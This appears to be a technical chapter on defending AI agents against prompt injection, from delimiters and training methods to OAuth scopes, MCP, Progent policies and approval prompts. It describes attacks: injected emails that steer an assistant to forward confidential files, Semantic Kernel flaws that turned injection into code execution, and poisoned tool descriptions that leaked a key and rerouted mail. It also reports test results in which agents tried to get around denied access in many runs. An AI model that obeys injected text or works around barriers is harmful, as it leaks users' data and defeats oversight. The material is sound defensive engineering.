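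Even when text is placed correctly, the rule the model is supposed to apply has a gap. As *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes it, a model should follow lower-priority text only when it doesn't conflict with higher-priority instructions. The user asked for a summary and nobody mentioned forwarding files, so the stranger's request to forward them contradicts no explicit instruction. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organization, so an email that calls for sharing them creates a clear conflict. An operator can create such conflicts on purpose by stating in the system prompt that tool results never authorize an action and that files must stay inside the company.

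### Delimiters and spotlighting

Developers were marking untrusted text with quotation marks or tags before APIs had a separate field for tool results. A fixed delimiter has an obvious weakness, since anyone who knows it can type the closing one and continue outside it. A random delimiter fixes this:

```python
def delimit(text):
    key = secrets.token_hex(8)
    return f"[data {key}]\n{text}\n[end of data {key}]"
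```

The system prompt states that text between such lines is data and never contains instructions. *MetaPI* (2026) uses one random delimiter for a whole run, so nobody could have included it in a text written before the run began. The function above generates a new key for each text, so an attacker can't use a delimiter that leaks during the run in the next text.

Delimiting is the simplest of three techniques that Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024 under the name spotlighting. The other two change the text itself, so that every part of it looks different from an instruction:

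| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Original | The invoice is due on Friday |
| Delimiting | [data 7f3a…] The invoice is due on Friday [end of data 7f3a…] |
| Marking every word | The^invoice^is^due^on^Friday |
| Encoding (Base64) | VGhlIGludm9pY2UgaXMgZHVlIG9uIEZyaWRheQ== |

Marking puts a sign between every two words, so the model doesn't have to track where the data started. Encoding separates the two kinds of text most sharply, but the model has to decode an email before summarizing it, and a weak model makes mistakes. The encoded text is also longer. Both marking and encoding can make it harder for an agent to copy something exactly, such as a file name with spaces. Detectors should read the text before the application marks or encodes it.

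Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2% on the GPT models of the time, with little effect on task performance. Tests on newer models have been much less encouraging, though they mostly use delimiting, the weakest form of spotlighting. The table below shows results from AgentDojo. The first three rows come from *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) and the last two from Dhouib and colleagues, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The last column is for sandwiching, in which the application repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

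| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.8% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 39.5% | 43.9% | 34.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 11.7% | 11.4% | 6.3% |

Spotlighting clearly helped on one model out of five, and attacks on Gemma succeeded slightly more often with it. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found similar variation with injections written in the style of the surrounding document. On Claude Haiku 4.5, spotlighting reduced their success from 14.4% (13 of 90 attacks) to 6.7% (6 of 90). That drop could be due to chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, spotlighting made no real difference.

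Sandwiching did better in every row of the table, perhaps because the user's request is then the last thing the model reads. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), whose attacks tamper with the information an agent needs for its task, sandwiching reduced average attack success from 17.0% to 10.4%, and agents still completed 98.5% of tasks when there was no attack. But in the study of camouflaged injections, it was the weakest defence and didn't help on two of the three models. It can also hurt performance when there is no attack. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, it lowered Gemma's score on a function-calling benchmark from 57% to 33%.

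Delimiters cost almost nothing, so they are still worth trying, but a developer has to test them on the model the application uses.

### Training a model to respect the marks

A delimiter is only as reliable as the model's tendency to respect it, which training can strengthen. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system, developer, user and tool messages and trains the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. In some training examples, a lower-level instruction fits the higher-level ones, and the model learns to follow it. In others, the two conflict, and the model learns to answer as if the lower-level instruction weren't there. Without the first kind of example, the model could learn to ignore users.

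StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues proposed in the same year, separates a prompt into an instruction part and a data part. Reserved tokens mark the boundary, and the application deletes those tokens from the data so that nobody can forge them. The training set mixes clean examples with examples like this one:

- **Instruction:** Summarize the email.
- **Data:** An email about an invoice, with an added request to write a poem.
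- **Target:** A summary of the email.

The model learns to produce the target, and the poem never appears as an answer. SecAlign, a successor published in 2025, adds the wrong answer to each example. Given an input *x* with an injection, *y*₊ is the response to the user's instruction (the summary) and *y*₋ is the response to the injected one (the poem). Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before training. For each example, training minimizes

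loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] )

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). This is direct preference optimization, a common method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. At the start, π and π₀ are identical, the bracket is zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the summary twice as likely and the poem ten times less likely. The bracket then becomes log 20, about 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.55. The constant β controls how strongly a given change in these probabilities affects the loss.

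Both methods trained models on injections built from a small number of templates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training teaches a model to recognize the injections it has seen, without requiring it to check whether its next action follows from the user's request.

### Resisting injections without ignoring useful guidance

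Training of this kind can also make a model too cautious. Dhouib and colleagues observed this in the earlier example of an agent that needs a code from the user's inbox to change a password. The original model entered the code, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for it, although the user had told it to finish without help. Its training data contained many examples in which following a tool output was wrong and few in which it was necessary.

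RAISED, their own method from October 2026, tries to preserve everything the original model did right. It has two stages:

1. **Generating examples.** A frozen copy of the model invents small simulated workplaces with tools, a user request and a program that checks success. Many of the requests can be completed only by following legitimate guidance in a tool output. The copy solves them, and the training program stores its probabilities for each next token. In a separate call, the copy then writes injections for some of the tool outputs without seeing the user's request.
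2. **Training.** A second copy, the student, reads the same history, sometimes clean and sometimes with the injections added. In both cases it learns to reproduce the probabilities that the frozen copy gave on the clean history.

At each position *i*, let *q*ᵢ be the frozen copy's stored distribution over the next token and *p*ᵢ the student's. The training program minimizes the sum of the divergences between them:

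loss = Σᵢ Σ_v *q*ᵢ(*v*) · log( *q*ᵢ(*v*) / *p*ᵢ(*v*) )

The inner sum runs over possible tokens *v* and is zero when the two distributions are equal. So the loss is zero if the student's predictions with the stranger's paragraph match the original model's predictions without it. Applying the same loss to clean histories discourages the student from drifting from the original in ordinary work.

SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign, is the natural comparison. These are the AgentDojo results:

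| Model and training | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, original | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, original | 11.7% | 48.5% | 39.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, SecAlign++ | 4.0% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, RAISED | 0.5% | 50.2% | 46.4% |

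On Gemma, the two methods stop about the same share of attacks, but RAISED lowers ordinary task completion by one point and SecAlign++ lowers it by seven. The difference is larger on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside content often contains instructions the agent has to follow. SecAlign++ reduced completion without attack there from 61.7% to 45.6%, while RAISED reduced it to 60.0%. On Nemotron, RAISED's advantage is mostly in security.

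All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so the results don't measure how well RAISED would resist an attacker who revises each attempt. RAISED also copies the original model's mistakes along with its strengths.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's approach is to train against an attacker that keeps learning. In July 2026, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, described a model that learns to find prompt injections by playing against defender models, which learn at the same time. One round goes as follows:

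1. The training program selects a task, a defender and a place that an outsider could plausibly write to, such as the body of an email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as obtaining private data.
2. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject texts that break the rules of the scenario, and the attacker gets no reward for these.
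4. The defender continues its task with the submitted text in place.
5. The attacker gets a reward if it reached its goal. The defender gets one if it resisted and completed the user's task. The program then updates both models.

As the defenders learn to resist simple attacks, those attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find others. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

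The tasks for direct injection extend those of *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for the instruction hierarchy. A higher-level message sets a rule that ordinary code can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker writes a lower-level message to make the model break it. For indirect injection, the researchers reused the tasks that train OpenAI's models to browse, program and call functions, and let the attacker edit one tool output or a few files.

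OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary on the company's website, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it fails one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The training did not reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary capabilities.

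The 0.05% measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data, while the main threat to a mail assistant is indirect injection. Results on unfamiliar material are more informative. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded some datasets, and all programming agents, from the robustness training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these tests. In a copy of a public injection contest, where GPT-Red could try its texts on the model and revise them, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. Resistance to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, the weakness Ye and colleagues had studied, rose from 5.2% with GPT-5.1 to 95.9%.

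These are large gains for an application that only has to switch to a newer model. But they vary widely between kinds of attack, so a developer can't infer a single failure rate for the mail assistant from them.

### Training on many copies of the same attack

The number of attacks in a training set is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports on an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B and retrained one copy of the model on each attacker's successes. Then they tested both copies on 40 tasks with three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

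| Source of the training attacks | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks collected | Worst attack success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The model trained on the larger collection was hijacked on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. That gap could be chance in a single test, but the researchers found the same pattern in three of their four setups. They had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so both rates are higher than they would be in a typical application. Because the comparison is between two trained models, it doesn't show that training made either one worse.

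According to the researchers, an attacker that finds a successful trick keeps rewording it. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. The model then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks and stays vulnerable to the rest.

He and colleagues, from the same three universities, had found signs of this in June. They added RL-Hammer's attacks, most of which followed two templates, to a training set for Qwen3-4B. The average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training helped overall, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

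PIPETTE, the remedy in the November experiment, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker for finding a new technique. It also trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. After training, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could revise their texts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%.

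Training can also miss a place where injections arrive. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 5.5, in which training the model to recognize injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted into the chat.

### What an API customer can change

A developer who only has API access decides where each piece of text goes in a request. They can keep untrusted text out of system and developer messages, pass it as a tool result, and give users a separate way to attach outside text so that the application can label it. They can also write explicit rules in the system prompt, add random delimiters, repeat the user's request, and choose among models.

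The provider decides which roles exist, how the tokenizer encodes their markers, and which attacks the model trains on. A customer usually can't inspect that training. A delimiter that helps one model may do nothing for another, so the customer has to rerun the application's injection tests whenever the model changes.

Developers who run an open model can also train it with a method like RAISED, whose code is public, or leave the model unchanged and train only the delimiters, as *LTBD* (2026) proposes.

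None of these measures lets the application refuse an action. If the model follows the stranger's paragraph despite its label, the resulting request to send a file looks like any other tool call.

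## Limiting what a tool call may do

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described how a compiler had destroyed a company's billing records. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept statistics and where the billing file was also stored. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file, which users had no permission to change, because the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, and David C applies the term to language models.

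A stranger can only add messages to the user's mailbox. The mail assistant, however, holds the user's credentials, so the mail server has no reason to refuse any request it sends. Hardy proposed that whoever names a file should also have to supply the permission to write to it. That is hard to do here because the model's request to forward a file carries no record of whose instructions led to it. But the application can give the assistant so little authority for each task that a stranger gains little by misdirecting it.

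ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023, were an early case. A plugin is a package or service that supplies tools, and users could switch on several in one conversation. In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page opened through one plugin could get ChatGPT to read the user's mail through another. Each plugin did what its maker intended, but no code checked whether the combined calls matched the user's request.

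### Six checks before a tool runs

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its present task needs. Suppose the user has asked for a summary, and the model, following the stranger's paragraph, asks to mail a confidential file to an outside address. Before it runs anything, the application can check:

1. whether the tool is available for this task, since a summary needs no outgoing mail
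2. whether the arguments are valid, for example whether the attachment is an existing file and the recipient is a single address
3. whose credentials the tool will use and what they permit, because the mail server will reject the message if they only allow reading
4. whether a rule allows these arguments, such as a rule that files may go only to colleagues
5. whether the user has to approve the call
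6. whether the data may go to that destination at all

The automatic checks on tools, arguments and rules should run before the request for approval, so that nobody is asked to approve a call the application would refuse anyway. All of these checks belong in the code that runs the tools. If the assistant can also reach the mail server from a command line, it can bypass a check on the mail tool.

### Offering only the tools a task needs

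AgentDojo includes a simple defence called the tool filter. Before the agent has read any outside text, the model receives the user's request and the full list of tools, and picks the ones it expects to need. The application withholds the rest for the whole task. Debenedetti and colleagues published these results for GPT-4o in 2024:

| Measure | No defence | Tool filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 47.7% | 6.8% |
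| Tasks completed without attack | 69.1% | 72.2% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.1% | 56.3% |

The filter didn't reduce ordinary task completion, and the small increase may be chance. It does well on AgentDojo because many of the user tasks only read data, while most of the attackers' goals involve sending or changing something. In 17% of the test cases, though, the tools the user needs are also enough for the attack. For example, an assistant asked to write to Anna needs a tool that can write to anyone, including the attacker.

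The filter also works poorly when nobody can tell at the start which tools a task will need. If a user says "do what Alice's email asks", the model can't choose the tools until it has read the email.

Even if the application withholds a tool's description, the model can still request that tool if it saw the name earlier in the conversation or in an injected text. The application also has to refuse such requests when they arrive.

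Developers can also make the tools narrower. For example, a tool can save a draft and leave the user to send it. Limiting a tool to replying to the sender is less safe than it looks, because in the mail example the sender is the stranger.

### Validating arguments the model wrote

Many model APIs can force a tool call to fit a declared structure, so that a search tool, for example, always receives a city as a string. But the structure doesn't limit what the string contains. Microsoft (2026) illustrated the risk in May with two flaws its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents.

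The first, CVE-2026-26030, was in a search tool. In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asks for hotels in Paris and the model calls the tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework pasted the city into a line of Python that filtered the hotel records, then executed that line. This is the same mistake as inserting user input directly into a SQL query. Anyone who could influence the city argument through prompt injection could run commands on the machine hosting the agent.

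Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger. Their code searched the line for a list of dangerous names before running it, and it also removed Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past both measures, because the list was incomplete and Python offers many ways to reach the same function. The repaired version lists what is allowed, such as comparisons and a few safe functions, and rejects everything else. Where a tool only has to compare values, it can avoid generating code altogether:

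```python
matches = [h for h in hotels if h["city"] == city]
```

Here the city stays a value whatever it contains, as in a parameterized query.

An agent was exposed only if it used a version of the Python package earlier than 1.39.4, with the package's in-memory store and default search settings. The flaw's public record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), dates from 19 February and lists the maximum severity score of 10. Developers had almost three months to upgrade before the detailed account appeared.

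The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in the helper functions that move files between the host machine and the isolated cloud container where Semantic Kernel can run model-written code. In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally marked the download function as a tool, so the framework offered it to the model. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and no code checked the path. An attacker could use an injection to plant a program on the host, outside the container. The upload functions also accepted any local path, so they could copy a host's credentials into the container.

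Removing the mark was enough to break the attack, because the model could no longer call the function. Microsoft also added a path check for developers who call the function from their own code. The fix came in version 1.71.0. For users who couldn't upgrade at once, Averlon's *CVE-2026-25592*, an entry in a security company's database, suggests a filter that checks the path in each call against a list of permitted paths.

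A path check has to work out the full path before comparing it, since a path can start inside a permitted folder and then lead out of it:

```python
def checked_path(name, folder):
    root = folder.resolve()
    path = (root / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(root):
        raise ValueError("path outside the permitted folder")
    return path
```

A developer can avoid file paths entirely for the mail assistant's attachments. The file search returns short identifiers, the model passes one to the mail tool, and the application looks up the file.

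Neither Semantic Kernel flaw required a fault in the model. The model turned a request into a tool call, as its developers intended, and the code that received the call trusted it. Microsoft concludes that developers should treat any argument a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for another agent framework, that also started from untrusted web content.

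A tool call with valid arguments can still be unauthorized. The stranger's address is a valid email address, so the application also has to check what the assistant's credentials permit and whether a rule allows the call.

### Credentials and OAuth scopes

Applications usually get access to a user's account through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize an application without giving it their password. The user signs in at an authorization server and approves the request. The server issues an access token, a string that the application attaches to each call. The token has scopes, such as `files:read`, that define what it permits.

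If the assistant only summarizes mail, its token needs only the scope for reading. The mail server will then reject any attempt to send, even if the application's own checks have a bug. Scopes are too coarse for a task that includes sending, because a scope for sending mail typically allows mail to anyone. The server would accept a message to an address the attacker chose as well as one to the intended recipient.

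The application should attach the token after the checks, so the model never sees it. A model that has read a token can repeat it in a message or a web address.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which applications connect models to plugins, which it calls servers. Its newest specification dates from 28 July 2026. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, announced that the next one is due on 30 March 2027. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a typical exchange goes like this:

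1. The application calls a file server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it requires, `files:read`.
2. The application sends the user to the authorization server. If the user agrees, it issues a token with that scope.
3. The application reads files with the token.
4. When the assistant later tries to change a file, the server refuses again and names `files:write`. The application can then ask the user for a token with both scopes.

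The last step is called step-up authorization. It lets an assistant start with few permissions, but an injection can also use it to trigger a request for more. If a stranger's text makes the model attempt to change a file, the server's refusal can lead to a consent screen, and the user may assume the task requires the extra permission. The application should therefore check its own rules before starting a step-up.

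Permissions also accumulate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, applications following the July revision keep previously requested scopes when they ask for new ones. This spares users repeated permission requests during a long task. But an assistant that runs for weeks could end up with every permission any of its tasks has needed, unless the application switches back to a narrower token when a task ends.

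A token's lifetime and audience matter mainly if someone steals it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens, so that a token leaked in a log soon stops working. It also requires every application to name the intended server when it requests a token, and every server to reject tokens issued for another. A token stolen from a calendar server then will not work on a file server. This became a requirement in the June 2025 revision (Parecki, 2025).

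The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received from the application to another service. For example, a mail plugin must get its own token to call the mail provider. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. Forwarding can bypass limits and monitoring that depend on the token's intended recipient. The provider's logs may attribute the plugin's requests to someone else, which makes incidents harder to investigate. And if a plugin forwards tokens without checking them, a thief can send stolen ones through it.

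The same guide uses "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hardy did, for forwarded tokens and for plugins that share a single identity at another service, where an attacker can exploit a user's earlier consent. The security company Corgea describes a broader version, in which a plugin uses its own wide privileges for a user or a manipulated model that should not have them. An example is a mail plugin that logs in as an administrator to serve every employee. Giving the plugin a separate token for each user at least limits an injection to what that user can reach.

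None of these rules detects that the stranger wrote the request, because an injected call uses the assistant's own token, which is unexpired, issued for the right server and has the right scope. OAuth does still limit how much an injection can do with the mailbox.

Applications may also have none of these protections. Authorization is optional in MCP, and plugins that run on the user's own machine should take their credentials from the local environment. Such a credential is often a key with full access and no expiry date. When a server doesn't state which scope a request needs, the application should request every scope the server lists, so a carelessly written list can result in a token with more access than necessary. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. According to Anthropic's *Bringing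 MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the July specification is the fifth, and a developer who connects a plugin should find out which of the five it follows.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a policy between the agent and its tools. The policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, states conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids calls that meet them. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the application blocks any call that matches no rule.

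Suppose the mail assistant's user asks for a summary of today's messages and wants it sent to Anna, a colleague. In Python, a policy in the same spirit might look like this:

```python
POLICY = {
    "read_mail": lambda a: a == {"folder": "inbox", "day": "today"},
    "send_mail": lambda a: set(a) == {"to", "subject", "body"}
                           and a["to"] == ["anna@example.com"],
}

def decide(tool, args):
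    rule = POLICY.get(tool)
    if rule is None:
        return "refused: this task does not use that tool"
    if not rule(args):
        return "refused: arguments not allowed for this task"
    return "allowed"
```

The assistant reads the inbox, which the first rule allows, and finds the stranger's paragraph. If the model follows the paragraph's instructions, it calls `search_files` to look for confidential files. The policy has no rule for `search_files`, so `decide` refuses the call, and the application returns the refusal to the model without running anything. If the model then tries to mail what it has read so far to the outside address, the application refuses that call too, because the rule for `send_mail` only allows mail to Anna.

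The model still has to finish the user's task, so it issues a call to send the summary to Anna, with a subject and a body. The fields and the recipient match the rule, so the application attaches its token and sends the message. If the model had added a blind copy to the stranger, the application would have refused the call because it had an extra field.

A developer can't write such a policy by hand for every request, so in Progent a language model writes it from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. Some tasks need more permissions as they proceed. In an example from Shi, He and colleagues, the user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account, so the agent now needs tools for reading mail and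 posting messages.

After a tool call, the model can therefore propose a new policy. It first decides whether an update is needed without seeing the tool's output, so an injection in that output can't influence this decision. The proposal itself does depend on the output. To keep an injection from adding permissions unnoticed, Progent compares the old policy *P* with the new policy *P′*. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that *P* allows. The application accepts the new policy automatically if

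*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A policy update takes effect at once if it only removes permissions, meaning that it allows no call that the old policy blocked. Otherwise it needs approval. To check this, a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, looks for a call that only the new policy allows. In the example, adding the tools for Alice's request needs approval, but restricting Slack messages to the user's own account does not. If an injection in one of the recent emails asks the agent to forward the inbox, an update that allowed the forwarding would also need approval.

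The evaluation used GPT-4o both as the agent and as the writer of policies:

| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, first policy only | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, with updates | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, with updates | 70.3% | 3.9% |

ASB, a second benchmark of injections against agents, has ten scenarios. Shi, He and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On AgentDojo, the team allowed harmless read-only tools for every task, and 6% of policy updates needed approval.

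The tests automatically approved all of those updates to imitate a user who agrees to everything. The solver's guarantee gives no protection in that setting, because every policy expansion takes effect. The low attack success rates therefore come from the policies the model wrote, which seldom allowed what the attacker needed. Most of the reduction in successful attacks comes from the first policy, which the model wrote before reading any outside text. A user who rejects suspicious expansions would have stronger protection than these results show.

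*Progent* and AgentDojo's tool filter address the same weakness, but *Progent* gives finer control. The filter can remove the mail tool, while *Progent* can keep it and allow mail only to Anna. Their attack success rates come from separate experiments in which the undefended agent's rate differed too, so the gap between 6.8% and 1.0% doesn't measure the benefit of finer control.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for covering only tool calls and for depending on correct, complete policies, which people easily get wrong. It also warns that an injection might loosen the policy through an update. The solver's check addresses this last risk if whoever approves updates is careful. Shi, He and colleagues accept that Progent can't stop an injection that only changes the text on the user's screen, or one that acts within the permissions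 the task needs, so the summary that goes to Anna can still contain the stranger's lies.

Since a model can write a policy that is too permissive, Progent also accepts fixed rules that apply to every task. An operator might forbid sending files outside the company, and a task's own policy can't override that. These rules check the values in a call. If the assistant looked up a recipient's address in a document an attacker could edit, the system would also need to track where the address came from.

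### Asking the user

Some tool calls are neither clearly safe nor clearly wrong. For example, the user may want to send a first message to a new customer, whose address won't be on any list of permitted recipients. The application can then hold the call and ask the user whether to proceed.

When the application asks the user to approve a message, it should show the real recipient, the full text and the attachments, using ordinary code to copy them from the call's arguments. The model's own description of the call isn't good enough, because the injection may have shaped it. MCP's guide similarly requires an application to show the exact command, without shortening it, when installing a plugin on the user's machine. After the user agrees, the application must execute exactly the call it displayed and ask again if any argument changes.

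People stop reading approval requests that they always answer the same way. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day, and one request in 1,000 comes from an injection. The user sees an injected request about once every 50 working days, among 999 harmless ones that look much the same. If rules could settle 980 of the harmless requests without asking, the user would answer only 20 in that time, including the attack, and would have a reason to read each one.

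Progent asks the user to approve changes to the policy instead of individual calls, which reduces the number of questions. One approval can cover every message to Anna for the rest of the task. But a rule is more abstract than a message with a name and an attachment, and the user has to work out what else the rule would allow. MCP's guide warns of a related problem with OAuth, where users decline a consent screen that lists too many permissions. It recommends requesting the permissions for one operation together, so that the user doesn't face a new screen at every step.

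A second model can handle some approvals in place of the user. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the Auto-review feature uses a separate model to check certain commands that would run outside a restricted environment and block those it considers unsafe. The user has fewer commands to approve, but the decision again depends on a model's judgment, which may be wrong.

Instead of building an approval step into the application, a developer can tell the agent when to ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of such a confirmation policy, which instructs the model to get the user's agreement before, for example, making a purchase or sending certain messages. The tasks took place in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous requests, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Each could be completed safely. The percentages are the shares of harmful outcomes:

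| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal. Astra, released in September 2026, made far fewer mistakes even without the policy. Adding it made little difference overall and didn't reduce data exfiltration.

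These figures measure agents' own mistakes, such as picking the wrong one of two similar files, not their resistance to prompt injection. The confirmation policy is also only an instruction, so the model decides when to request confirmation. An injection that gets the model to send a file might also get it to skip the confirmation. An application that holds every outgoing file until the user clicks a button doesn't depend on the model's decision.

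An agent that receives a refusal may also look for another way to do the same thing. OpenAI tested this without any prompt injection by starting agents just after they had met a barrier, such as a denied access request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. After a refusal from Auto-review, Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. A developer who adds a rule for one tool therefore has to consider which other tools could achieve the same result.

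### Where data may go

The mail assistant can leak data through tools other than the one that sends mail. It might share a file by link, invite an outsider to a meeting and put the file's contents in the description, or add text to a document that other people can read. A rule about recipients has to cover all of these tools, preferably in one function that they all call.

Reading a web page also sends data, because the request contains the page's address and confidential text can be added to the end of an address. Policies that allow all read-only tools, as the Progent tests did for harmless ones, need an exception for web access. The application can restrict the assistant to a list of permitted sites or to the exact addresses the user supplied.

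Operators can contain attacks that get past the application by routing all outgoing traffic from the machine that runs the tools through an egress proxy, which forwards requests only to permitted destinations. This would also have reduced the damage from the Semantic Kernel flaws, since commands running on the host could not have contacted an attacker's server directly. They could still have altered files on the host or used services the proxy permits.

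MCP's guide recommends an egress proxy for a different reason. A malicious plugin can give the application an address inside the operator's own network, where requests may reach services that outsiders can't. The proxy can also block those internal addresses. It has to check redirects, because a permitted site can redirect a request to a forbidden one. It also has to check the address used for the actual connection, since an attacker's domain can point to a harmless address during an earlier check and to an internal one a moment later. The guide advises against hand-coding the address checks, because attackers can write the same address in forms that homemade code misses.

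A permitted destination can still deliver data to the attacker. If the proxy allows connections to the company's mail provider, it allows mail to any address the provider serves. If it allows a file-sharing service, the attacker can open an account there. The proxy can read only the service's name, so the application still has to check which account or address will receive the data.

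## Vetting plugins and the text they return

A plugin's tool descriptions and tool results can both contain injected instructions. When the application connects to the plugin, it receives a name, a description and a list of parameters for each tool, and it includes them in every request so that the model can call the tools. When the model calls one, the application adds the result to the conversation. Descriptions are easier to overlook, because they enter the model's input even if the user never needs the plugin.

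### Poisoned and changed descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor, a coding agent. Both used a plugin whose only tool added two numbers, but the tool's description also contained instructions to the model. In the first experiment, the agent followed these instructions, reading a private login key and passing it to the plugin as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call but showed only a shortened version that left out the key.

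For the second experiment, Invariant Labs also connected a legitimate email plugin. The adding tool's description gave a false technical reason for sending all mail to a different address. When the user asked for an email to a particular person, the agent used the legitimate email tool but addressed the message to the attacker. The agent didn't have to call the adding tool, and the wrong address appeared only in the arguments of the email call. A rule that allows mail only to permitted recipients would have stopped the call, regardless of the text in the model's context.

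A plugin can replace its description after approval, so reading the description beforehand isn't enough. Security researchers call this replacement a rug pull. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a plugin's list of tools can change and the plugin should notify the application, but a malicious plugin can leave out the notice. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), applications have no built-in way to detect the change.

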